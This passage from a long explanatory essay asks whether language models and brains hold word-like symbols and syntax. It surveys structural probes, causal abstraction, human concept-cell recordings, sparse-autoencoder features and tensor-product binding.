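Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in ELMo and BERT, two early language models. Such a model has an activation vector for each word in a sentence. Writing hᵢ and hⱼ for the vectors of two words, the structural probe predicts the number of links between them as

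‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The probe subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the result by a matrix B, and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers. Training adjusts only B, bringing the predictions as close as possible to the true distances between all pairs of words within each sentence of a collection annotated by linguists. The probe must then predict distances in new sentences using the same B. To recover a tree, the researchers connect all the words in a sentence in the way that gives the smallest total predicted distance.

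Squared distance suits trees because of Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose each link is a step of length 1, at right angles to all the others. Two words three links apart are then √3 apart in a straight line, and squaring gives 3. So for any tree, a space with enough dimensions can place the words so that the squared distance between any two equals the number of links between them.

Hewitt and Manning compared the trees with linguists' annotations of newspaper text.

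| Source of the tree | Links correct |
|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next one | 48.9% |
| Probe on ELMo's vectors for words out of context | 26.8% |
| Probe on those vectors after an untrained network has mixed them | 59.8% |
| Probe on ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| Probe on BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

Neither model had received any trees in training. The information also fit in a small number of dimensions. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024, but the probe stopped improving once B kept 64 or 128. A second probe used the length of each transformed vector to predict how far a word was from the top of the tree. It found the top word in about 90 per cent of sentences.

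The untrained network is the most informative comparison. Its connections were random, so it contained no knowledge of English grammar, yet the probe got more links right with it than the method of joining neighbouring words did. Some of the probe's success therefore comes from its own training. The evidence that BERT-large learned something about trees is the 23-point difference between its score and the untrained network's.

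John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check, called a control task, in 2019. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be a 4 and "of" always a 9, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Since the labels mean nothing, there is no reason to expect the language model to encode them, and the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. If it does almost as well on these labels as on grammatical ones, its success with grammar is little evidence that the model encodes grammar. If it does much better on grammar, it has found something that was already in the model. But the locust's code would pass this test too, because the nerve does carry information about wing position.

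### Where the probes fail

The structural probe cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", because "bites" is linked to each noun in both sentences and all the distances are the same. In 2024, Pablo Diego-Simón and colleagues introduced the polar probe, which also recovers the type and direction of each link. It treats a link as an arrow from one word to the other in the transformed space. Training pushes the cosine of the angle between two arrows towards 1 if they represent the same relation, such as "subject of", and towards 0 if they represent different ones. The arrow's length then indicates whether two words are linked, the line it lies on indicates which relation they have, and the way it points indicates which word depends on the other.

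These aims can conflict. If the same relation occurs twice in a row, the two arrows should be parallel. Two parallel steps of length 1 give a squared distance of 4, but the distance in the tree is 2. Training has to balance the aims, so the probe cannot represent every tree perfectly.

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested both probes on layer 16 of BERT-large and two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They trained the probes on about 11,800 annotated sentences from the web and tested them on 80,000 sentences built to vary one feature at a time. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also fell for words deep in the tree. At a depth of ten links, the probes were about as accurate as the model's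 raw activity without a probe.

The probe had trouble even with "The keys to the cabinet are big", where it tended to link "are" to both "keys" and "cabinet". It made more mistakes when the nouns were both singular or both plural, so that either could agree with the verb. People also have trouble with such sentences, but typically when one noun is singular and the other plural, as when someone writes "the key to the cabinets are". In sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the probe did best on the innermost pair, "fox protects", where the words are adjacent. Using the raw activity instead of the probe worked just as well on that pair.

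So part of what looks like a grammatical tree is a record of which words are close together. But the probes still did far better overall than a method that used word order alone, so this explains only part of the result. The predictability of the words made little difference, as one would expect of syntax, since nonsense can be grammatical too. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probes may have failed because most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, because the model encodes trees in a form that no linear probe can read, or because it encodes some trees wrongly. We can't determine which from the probes' errors alone.

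### Separating syntax from meaning

Another approach is to average out everything except syntax. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, using about 2,000 pairs of short sentences. The sentences in each pair, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush", had the same sequence of word classes but unrelated meanings. The researchers averaged the model's vectors for many sentences with the same sequence to get a syntactic average for that sequence. To get a semantic average for each sentence, they used its translations into six languages, including Arabic and Turkish, which share its meaning but not its word order.

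They then removed one average at a time. If X is a sentence's vector and S is its syntactic average, the new vector is

X − (X·S / |S|²) S

This subtracts only the part of X that lies in the direction of S. The researchers tested the result by training a linear classifier to identify the word-class pattern, and by checking whether, of all the paraphrases in the collection, the sentence's own was among the three closest to it. The table gives the best score from any layer.

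| What they removed | Pattern identified | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's semantic average | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| The sentence's syntactic average | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Another sentence's semantic average | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Another pattern's syntactic average | 0.81 | 0.85 |

In the last two rows, which are controls, removing an arbitrary average did little damage. Removing the right syntactic average nearly eliminated the pattern and slightly improved the search for paraphrases. By this measure, the two kinds of information separate cleanly. They separate less cleanly by another measure, based on which sentences are each other's nearest neighbours. Removing meaning left syntactic similarity almost intact, but removing syntax noticeably reduced the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that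 removing syntax also removes information that meaning depends on, such as each noun's position relative to the verb.

"Syntax" in this experiment means a sequence of word classes, which captures much less structure than a tree. "I ate the mango with a spoon" has the same sequence as "I liked the twist in the plot", although "with a spoon" modifies "ate" and "in the plot" modifies "the twist". A system could store such a sequence as a plain list. The two averages together accounted for at most about 40 per cent of the squared length of the vectors in the middle layers, so they left out most of the model's representation of a sentence.

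Grammaticality can be clearer in a model's internal representations than in its output. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made ungrammatical versions of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a linear probe to tell the two sets apart, using six open models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. On sentences that linguists had judged, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical better than the probability the model gave to each sentence. It was worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, so it was not just detecting odd content. A probe trained only on English also worked to some extent in other languages. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, it scored a randomly chosen grammatical Swedish sentence above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one 83 per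 cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for probability.

This result raises the question about the locust again. If the activity distinguishes good sentences from bad ones better than the model's probabilities do, the model may not be using all of that information. Or it may be using all of it, because a sentence's probability also depends on things other than grammar, such as how common its words are and how likely the event it describes is. We can't tell from the probe which explanation is right.

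### Changing the activity

To find out whether a system uses a signal, an investigator has to change the signal and see what else changes, as the experimenters did with the locust. In a language model, the usual method is to run the model on two inputs and copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other. If the model uses that part to represent a plural subject, copying it into a run with a singular subject should produce a plural verb. The studies of trees described above did not do this. Acevedo and colleagues changed the vectors but did not have the model generate text from the changed vectors.

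If changing a signal has no effect, the system may still use that signal, because it may have another copy. Wang and colleagues found that probes did fairly well even on small, random sets of artificial neurons, which suggests that information about grammaticality is spread widely through the model. Erasing it in one place might therefore change nothing.

Changing a network's internal state can also mislead an investigator, even when the change has the expected effect on the output. Suppose a network contains three numbers. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second can affect the verb but is always 0 in normal operation, which makes it a dormant pathway. The third is also 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and it normally determines the verb. The network adds the third number to twice the second and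 produces a plural verb if the total is positive.

An investigator who doesn't know this notices that the average of the first two numbers is 0.5 for plural subjects and −0.5 for singular ones. She takes a plural sentence and changes the average to −0.5 without changing the difference between the two numbers.

| | First | Second | Third | Third plus twice second | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
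| Plural subject | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | plural |
| Singular subject | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | singular |
| Plural subject after the change | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | singular |

The change has exactly the effect she predicted. The average carries perfect information about the subject, and changing it changes the verb, but the network never used the average. The information came from the first number, which has no effect on the verb. Changing the average worked only because it also changed the second number, which affects the verb but normally carries no information. She could have discovered this by changing the numbers one at a time, or by noticing that no sentence ever puts the network into the state she created.

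Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange, Atticus Geiger and Neel Nanda pointed out this danger in 2024 and called it an interpretability illusion. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Geiger, disputed their argument in a reply. Whether or not we call such cases illusions, they show that the right kind of effect is not enough unless we also know how it came about.

### When any algorithm fits any network

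Researchers may want to know whether a network carries out a whole algorithm with several steps, not just whether one signal matters. An approach called causal abstraction makes this question precise. The researcher matches parts of the network's activity to the algorithm's variables. If the match is right, changing one of those parts should always have the same result as changing the corresponding variable.

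One test case is a task involving a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. The correct answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one pair matches. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then checks whether the two comparisons agree. In earlier work, Geiger and colleagues had trained a network on this kind of task and found no set of neurons that matched either comparison. But when they rotated the space of activation vectors, they found both comparisons. A rotation is a linear map, like the matrix in the structural probe, but a rotation does not stretch or flatten the space.

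The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without a limit such as linearity, one can match almost any algorithm to any network that solves the same task. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activity at every layer, that each layer can be put into a state that leads to any given output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit. A complicated enough map can then run the algorithm itself by recovering the input from the activity, calculating what the algorithm would output after a change, and putting the network into a state that produces that output.

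Their experiments went further than the proof by including networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to choose between them. The researchers tested the Pythia family of language models, whose versions with 31 and 70 million parameters never learn this task. With a flexible non-linear map, they matched the algorithm perfectly to networks with random connections, which had learned nothing. When they used a linear map, the match was close to perfect only in a fully trained model, and it improved roughly in step with the model's performance.

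The match also depended on familiar names, since the non-linear map failed when the researchers fitted it on one set of names and tested it on another. They take this to suggest that generalisation should be central to such research. But they could not justify their preference for linear maps. These sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they may also "learn the task". The dilemma is that a researcher may miss structure that is really there if she allows only linear maps, but will find whatever structure she looks for if she allows any map.

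In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem but deny that it is a disaster. They are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, because an investigator can use a map of this kind to work out how to control the network. But they think such a claim can be true without explaining much. Their example is a circuit for the puzzle about pairs that works out the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. Another part of the circuit records whether the shapes match, but the answer does not depend on it. With a suitable map, this circuit counts as implementing the obvious algorithm, even though its record of the shapes is like the locust's code. To imitate a change in the comparison of shapes, an experimenter has to rewrite how the rest of the circuit works.

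Geiger and colleagues consider an explanation good if it predicts what a system will do in new situations. A child who solves the puzzle by comparing the comparisons should also solve it when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. Geiger and colleagues cite similar findings for language models. Researchers used only linear maps to find which variables a model uses, and knowing those variables helped predict how the model would handle variants of a task. In one case, the variants gave a price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

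They also partly defend linear maps, arguing that if a linear map can extract some information, later stages of the system can probably extract it easily too. They know of no case in which a pretrained large language model represents such a variable non-linearly. However, some small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do use a non-linear representation. These networks store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size, so one direction can hold several occurrences of a symbol at different magnitudes. Any syntax needs a way to order items, and a search limited to linear maps would miss this one.

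Geiger and colleagues' reply preserves causal abstraction as a method, but it makes the existence of inner sentences harder to establish. If every capable network implements every suitable algorithm, then showing that a network implements one that manipulates symbols is not a discovery. Researchers would also have to show that this description predicts the network's behaviour better than rival descriptions do.

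### What a demonstration would need

Suppose a researcher claims that a model represents "keys" as the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" and uses this to choose between "is" and "are". She must first show that the subject can be decoded from the model's internal representations, even in sentences where it is not the noun nearest the verb. Her probe should do much better on the trained model than on an untrained copy, and much better with real grammatical labels than with arbitrary ones.

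The investigator then has to show that the model uses the structure she decoded. If she edits the model's activity to make "cabinet" the subject, the verb should change from "are" to "is" and unrelated behaviour should stay the same. The edited activity should be of a kind that real sentences produce, and the effect should pass through parts of the network that normally vary with the subject. If the edit has no effect, she should look for other copies of the information before concluding that the model ignores it. She also needs to decide what kind of map between activity and structure to allow before she sees the results, and to test the map on nouns and constructions that she did not use to fit it.

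To represent the subject of a sentence, the model must also be able to misrepresent it. Geiger and colleagues include this among their conditions for representation, along with carrying information and using it. When the model writes "the keys to the cabinet is", its activity should represent "cabinet" as the subject, and this should explain the mistake. If a researcher adjusts her map after every mistake, she can always make the activity fit the output, but then nothing could count as a misrepresentation.

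All this would show that the model represents a fact about English grammar. To show that its own representations have parts, she would also have to find where each part is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between a network and an algorithm under every matching intervention may not tell us where in the network each variable is. She would need to change the noun while keeping its role, change the role while keeping the noun, and find that several of the model's abilities change accordingly. After one edit, the model should choose a different verb, give a different answer when asked what is in the room, and draw different conclusions from the sentence.

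## Candidate words: single neurons, groups of neurons and learned features

Candidates for words range from single neurons in the human brain to patterns across many neurons and directions in a language model's activation vectors. To count as the analogue of a word, a candidate has to appear in many different combinations, make the same contribution to each, and affect what the system does next. Most experiments test only one or two of these requirements. Finding a neuron that fires whenever someone looks at a bunch of keys, for example, does not by itself show that the neuron meets any of the three, because looking at keys need not involve combining anything.

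### Cells that respond to one person

Surgeons sometimes place fine electrodes deep in the brains of people with epilepsy to find out where their seizures begin, and some of these patients take part in experiments while the electrodes are in. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight such patients in the medial temporal lobe, a region essential for memory that includes the hippocampus. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. When a picture made a cell respond, the researchers later showed the patient three to eight different pictures of the same person or thing.

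They recorded 993 units, each either a single neuron or a few neurons whose signals the electrode could not separate. In the later sessions, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and these responded on average to less than 3 per cent of the pictures. Of these, 51 responded to a particular person, building, animal or food across different pictures. One unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to pictures of anyone else as Catwoman. It also responded to the written words "Halle Berry". Eight of the 132 units responded both to pictures of a person or thing and to its written name.

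One patient mistook photographs of the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House. A unit in this patient's hippocampus fired in response to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera", so its firing matched the building the patient thought they were seeing. A representation should be able to misrepresent, and this looks like a natural example.

The best-known unit in the study responded to all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston on her own and hardly at all to other faces. But it did not respond to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. This counts against calling the unit a word for Aniston, because a word for her should also occur in thoughts about the couple. However, the patient may have been paying attention to Pitt.

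Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, later used a stricter definition, calling a unit a concept cell only if it responds to exactly one of the pictures shown and also to the matching written name. Of the 1,415 units they recorded in 17 patients, 314 responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those were concept cells. The patients learned a short illustrated story made from the pictures and then retold it from memory. In the hippocampus and amygdala, concept cells fired more in the five seconds before their picture reappeared than while the patient was recalling other items. The picture was not on the screen then, so the cells were responding to something the patient was remembering. While the patients slept that night, the cells for the story's contents became active together again, but not in the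 order of the story.

### The same cell in different stories

If a cell makes the same contribution to every thought about a person, its response should not depend on what else the thought contains. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested this with pairs of stories. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and spots Jackie Chan. A second story put Chan in a different setting, and another pair featured a second celebrity in two different settings. Among 737 units in nine patients, 33 responded to one of the chosen people or places, and only one of these responded differently to the two stories.

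A decoder using all the recorded cells identified the person 84 per cent of the time but told the stories apart only 46 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent in both cases. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, so Rey and colleagues also tested whether the responses to the two stories were equivalent, and found that they were in at least 95 per cent of cases. The result surprised the researchers because hippocampal cells in rats and monkeys tend to change their responses when the surroundings or the task changes. However, every story gave the time, the place, the person and the action in that order, so the experiment varied what accompanied the person but not the person's position in the story.

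*Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) reports more exceptions among 3,109 neurons recorded in 16 patients. In each trial the patient read a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", then saw two pictures in turn and chose the one that better answered it. The firing of 597 neurons depended on the picture, and the firing of 200 depended on the question. One neuron fired at a biscuit whatever the question was. Another fired during every picture if the question had been "Older?" Of the 597 neurons, 73 also depended on the question. One of these fired at a hamburger, and fired more strongly when the question was which item the patient had last seen in real life. Only 50 neurons responded to a specific combination of picture and question, such as a train when the question was which image was brighter.

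This arrangement is more like a vocabulary than like the one-unit-per-thought networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. Most neurons for things were separate from neurons for questions, so any thing could be combined with any question. "Older?" even resembles a predicate, although the recordings do not show that anything in the brain applies it to the biscuit. The activity of both groups varied with how well patients did the task, which suggests that the brain uses this activity, but nobody tested this by altering it.

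Some of these cells also respond to pronouns. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) reports that hippocampal cells selective for a noun became active again when the patient read a pronoun that referred to it. ScienceAlert's *Pronouns are closely linked to names in our brains, study finds* describes a cell that fired at "Shrek" in a sentence about Shrek and Courtney Love, and then at "he" but not "she" in a later sentence. When the first sentence did not mention Shrek, "he" had no effect. Since the cell responded to both "Shrek" and "he", it was not tracking English words. It behaved as an inner word for Shrek would if the reader's inner sentence contained that word in place of the pronoun.

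### One cell or a pattern of cells

Some neuroscientists think a single cell can stand for a concept. *An extension of the localist representation theory* supports this view by citing a hippocampal neuron that responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. But the same neuron also responded, more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied that each of their cells coded for only one thing, partly because they had found the right pictures so easily. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people and things, and each unit responds to just one of them. With the 47 units of an average session and 94 pictures, the researchers could expect less than one match in every two sessions, but they found about six responsive units per session. They improved their odds by choosing some of the pictures after asking patients about themselves, but each unit still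 probably responds to several things, one of which the researchers happened to show.

Reviewers of this research generally favour groups of cells over single neurons. According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, each concept is represented by a group of cells called a cell assembly. Seeing a person's face or reading their name activates part of the assembly, which then activates the rest. On this account, a token of the inner word for Halle Berry would be activity in the whole assembly, and the cell an electrode happens to reach is only one member.

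Assemblies can also share neurons. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* describes a neuron that responded to pictures of the inside and outside of an airplane, and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!* When researchers repeatedly show two pictures together, a neuron that responded to only one can start responding to both within hours. If the neuron were a word, learning such an association would change its meaning, but if the assembly is the word, two assemblies may only have come to share a neuron. Not every association has this effect. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* found no permanent change in what the neurons responded to when the relations between concepts varied from trial to trial.

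A representation spread over many cells can still be a word, just as a row of Dennett's light bulbs can stand for one number. A pattern of neurons could serve as a word if the same pattern, or one that the rest of the brain treats as the same, occurred in every thought about the same thing.

### Words heard in sentences

In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in 13 people who listened to sentences while awake during brain surgery. The neurons were in a region of the left prefrontal cortex that includes parts of the brain's language network. The researchers sorted the words into nine categories, such as food, animals and actions, using a statistical measure of which words occur in similar contexts.

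Of 287 neurons, 48 responded selectively to one or more categories of words. A decoder using their combined activity could pick the right category for new words 36 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. The neurons' activity differed more between "sun" and "son" than between words that sound different but belong to the same category, such as "son" and "dad", so they were not just responding to sounds.

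These categories are much broader than words. A cell that responds to food cannot distinguish a thought about salad from one about cake, so it carries at most one component of a word's meaning.

The responses also depended on the sentence. When people heard the same words in random order, as in "to pirate with in bike took is one", the average selectivity of nine neurons fell from 0.34 to 0.19, on a scale where 0 means that a neuron responds to all categories alike and 1 means that it responds to only one. Jamali and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent meanings in context and do not simply respond to words as fixed memories. A defender of inner words could reply that people listening to a jumble form few thoughts, and so have little use for inner words.

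The decoder was right for 26 per cent of the most predictable tenth of words, but for only 10 per cent of the least predictable tenth, which is no better than guessing. Yet listeners most need to register a word's meaning when the word is unexpected. Some of the decoder's success may therefore come from activity that reflects what the listener expects or what the sentence is about, rather than the word itself. The brain may also take longer to represent an unexpected word than the half-second the researchers analysed.

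Hippocampal recordings made during speech look quite different from those made with pictures. *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus* (Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues, 2025) recorded hundreds of neurons to test whether the brain represents a word's meaning as a distributed pattern, as language models do. Yan and Hayden (2026) report that hippocampal neurons respond to many unrelated words, with no simple match between neurons and words. Concept cells may seem more selective partly because of how researchers look for them. They choose pictures that make a cell fire strongly and set a high threshold for counting a response, so they could miss weaker responses to many other things.

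In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) draw the stronger conclusion that distributed patterns can handle how much language depends on context, and that systems of symbols and rules never could. But a pattern that changes with context could still have a part that stays the same. To find such a part, researchers need to record the patterns for the same item in deliberately different combinations.

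### Strokes that monkeys reuse

Tian, Garzón Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex*, applied this kind of test to movements. They trained two macaques to trace shapes on a touchscreen. Without being shown how to draw the shapes, each monkey settled on its own habitual stroke for each one. Tian and colleagues proposed that these strokes were "action symbols", discrete units that the monkeys could recombine.

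The monkeys' drawings supported this. Each monkey used the same stroke for a shape even when the shape's size or position changed. When the researchers showed figures partway between a U and a circle, the monkeys mostly drew one or the other, and for the figure on the borderline they switched from trial to trial. The monkeys also copied complicated new figures that could be drawn in many ways. More than 74 per cent of the strokes in these copies closely matched one of the monkey's own habitual strokes, while fewer than 21 per cent matched one of the other monkey's. Fewer than 43 per cent matched artificial strokes made by joining the first half of one habitual stroke to the second half of another, so the monkeys were reusing whole strokes and not just fragments.

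Tian and colleagues recorded from eight regions of the frontal cortex at once, with about 48 units in each. The evidence for action symbols was strongest in the ventral premotor cortex, a region involved in planning hand movements. Activity there indicated which stroke was coming before the monkey moved, and a decoder trained on shapes in one part of the screen also worked on shapes elsewhere. When the monkey saw the same borderline figure, the activity moved towards one of two patterns, depending on which stroke the monkey was about to draw. The pattern for a stroke was also similar whether the monkey drew it alone or as part of a complicated figure.

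The borderline figures help with the problem Shagrir's circuit raised of how to divide a continuous quantity into symbols. In this region, a gradual change in the picture produced an abrupt change in activity. The monkey's brain therefore set the boundary between two symbols, rather than the investigator's choice of how to group the data.

The study involved only two animals, and the researchers recorded activity without changing it. The activity probably does affect the drawing, since it predicts the stroke and the region connects to the primary motor cortex and the spinal cord. But these symbols stand for actions, so a sequence of them is a plan, which can succeed or fail but is not true or false. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that symbols in animals may lack properties of human language and mathematics, such as rules that apply to their own results. Still, this is the clearest case of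 a brain reusing discrete parts in new combinations.

### Directions in a language model

In language models, as in the hippocampus during speech, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore usually look for directions in the space of activation vectors. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model has a vector for each concept and represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], so the vector for "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5].

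An investigator sees only the total and has to work out what went into it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to do this from a large collection of a model's activation vectors. It approximates each vector x as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a learned direction of length 1, called a feature, and each f is a number, zero or more, that gives the feature's strength. The constant b is the same for every vector. The dictionary usually has many more features than x has numbers, but for any one vector almost all the strengths are zero. The autoencoder calculates each strength as

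fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ)

where the weights wᵢ and the threshold cᵢ are also learned. In the standard version, training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared distance penalises a poor copy of x. The sum of strengths penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the weight of this second penalty relative to the first. The formula has no term for meaning, so researchers name a feature afterwards by looking at the text that activates it.

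Many features are easy to name. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The claim that Claude has a "universal" language of thought comes from this work. To find features, they used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what part of each layer computes instead of copying the layer's activity. Some features related to smallness and to opposites were active in all three languages, while others depended on the language of the question.

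They then replaced these features one group at a time. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question. When they replaced the features for opposites with those for synonyms, it gave a synonym of "small". Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. So the model uses these features, and each group has much the same effect when the others change. None of the experiments on human concept cells described above provides evidence for both. However, the shared features had more direct connections to English output than to output in the other languages.

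Neuroscientists have begun to use these features to study the brain. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) uses them instead of whole activation vectors to describe what the human language cortex responds to. The approach is meant to avoid explaining one black box with another, but it can do so only if the features are meaningful units.

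### Do features form a fixed vocabulary?

Different searches of the same model often find different features, although they should find the same ones if features are the model's words. With a larger dictionary, one feature may split into several. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and a larger dictionary for the same model had three features in its place. This splitting is not a serious problem by itself, because English also has specific words like "terrier" alongside general ones like "dog".

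The training formula gives a better reason for suspicion. In the "dogs jump" example, the vector for "dogs" has a length of about 2.0 and the vector for "jump" about 1.9, so using a feature for each incurs a penalty of 3.9λ. A single feature pointing in the direction of their total, [2.6, 1.5], would copy it equally well with a strength of only 3.0, the total's length, and so incur a penalty of 3.0λ. If a phrase is common enough to be worth a place in the dictionary, the formula favours a feature for the phrase over features for its words, even if the model itself builds the phrase from two parts.

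The penalty on active features can also lead one feature to absorb part of another. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues described a feature that was active for words beginning with S but not for "short". The feature for "short" already included the information that the word begins with S, so activating both would have increased the penalty. A word-analogue should not be missing from combinations it belongs in just because leaving it out reduces a penalty.

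The results also vary between runs. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same activity from the model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. The autoencoders shared only about 30 per cent of their features. In the same year Thomas Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on networks with random connections could produce features that scored about as well on an automatic test of interpretability as those from trained models. Features therefore need the same comparison with an untrained network as probes do.

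Patrick Leask and colleagues asked in 2025 whether autoencoders find canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. When they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, some captured information that the smaller one had missed, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, which broke many of them down into parts. The parts of a feature for Einstein, for example, included being a scientist and a connection with Germany. Leask and colleagues concluded that there may be no single right size for a dictionary, and that researchers should choose one to suit their purpose.

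These results are better evidence that the dictionaries are flawed than that the models lack a vocabulary. A method can fail to recover a vocabulary that exists, and Lindsey and colleagues' exchanges worked even though another dictionary might have divided the concepts differently. But if several ways of dividing them support equally good interventions, the question of which features are the model's real words may have no answer. It is more useful to test which differences later layers respond to, as it was for the voltages in Shagrir's circuit.

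McCoy and colleagues specify the elements of an input in advance, such as the words of a sentence, instead of learning a dictionary. They fit one vector to each element and one to each position, because a plain sum of features would be the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". In seven language models, representations built from these vectors closely approximated the model's own. This is evidence for reusable parts that does not depend on what an autoencoder tends to learn, although the researchers supplied the list of parts.

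## Binding words to roles inside a vector

A plain sum of word vectors loses the order of the words. Suppose the vector for "John" is (2, 1) and the vector for "Mary" is (1, 3). These add up to (3, 4) in both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Order also matters in arithmetic, where 4 − 7 is not 7 − 4, and in logic, where "if P, then Q" does not mean "if Q, then P".

The network could have unrelated vectors for John as subject and John as object, like the "John-agent" and "John-patient" units that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. But a network with 10,000 words and 50 roles would then have to learn 500,000 separate vectors. With a general rule for combining any word with any role, it would need only 10,050.

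Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed a rule that solves it with a kind of multiplication called the tensor product.

### Multiplying a word by its role

Let the vectors for the subject and object roles be (1, 1) and (1, −1), respectively. To bind John to the subject role, we multiply each number in John's vector by each number in the role's vector and arrange the results in a grid. The first row comes from John's 2 and the second from John's 1. We then add the grids for all the words in the sentence. The verb would have its own role, but we leave it out to keep the numbers small.

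| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John as subject | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Mary as object | 1, −1 | 3, −3 |
| Sum: John loves Mary | 3, 1 | 4, −2 |
| Mary as subject | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| John as object | 2, −2 | 1, −1 |
| Sum: Mary loves John | 3, −1 | 4, 2 |

The two sentences now have different grids, and we can recover the words from either one. To find the subject, we multiply each row by half the subject vector, which means adding the row's two numbers and halving the total. For "John loves Mary" this gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which is John's vector. For "Mary loves John" it gives (1, 3), which is Mary's. This works because multiplying the subject vector by the object vector gives 1 − 1 = 0, which removes the object's word. Multiplying the subject vector by itself gives 1 + 1 = 2, so we halve the result to get the subject's word back.

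Recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a combination of the others, so the role vectors don't have to be at right angles like these. With two numbers per vector, only two roles can meet this condition, and adding a third role for the verb would require longer vectors. Recovery can still be quite accurate when there are more roles than numbers per vector. If the subject and object roles had the same vector, the two sentences would again be indistinguishable.

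A bound structure can also fill a role. Aydede describes how to bind "loves" and "Mary" to their places in the predicate, bind the predicate to its place in the sentence, and then bind the sentence to the left-hand side of an "and". This gives the scheme the kind of reusable rule that productivity seems to require. But the grid grows with each level of binding. If word vectors have 100 numbers and role vectors have 50, binding a word to a role produces 5,000 numbers, and binding the result to another role produces 250,000.

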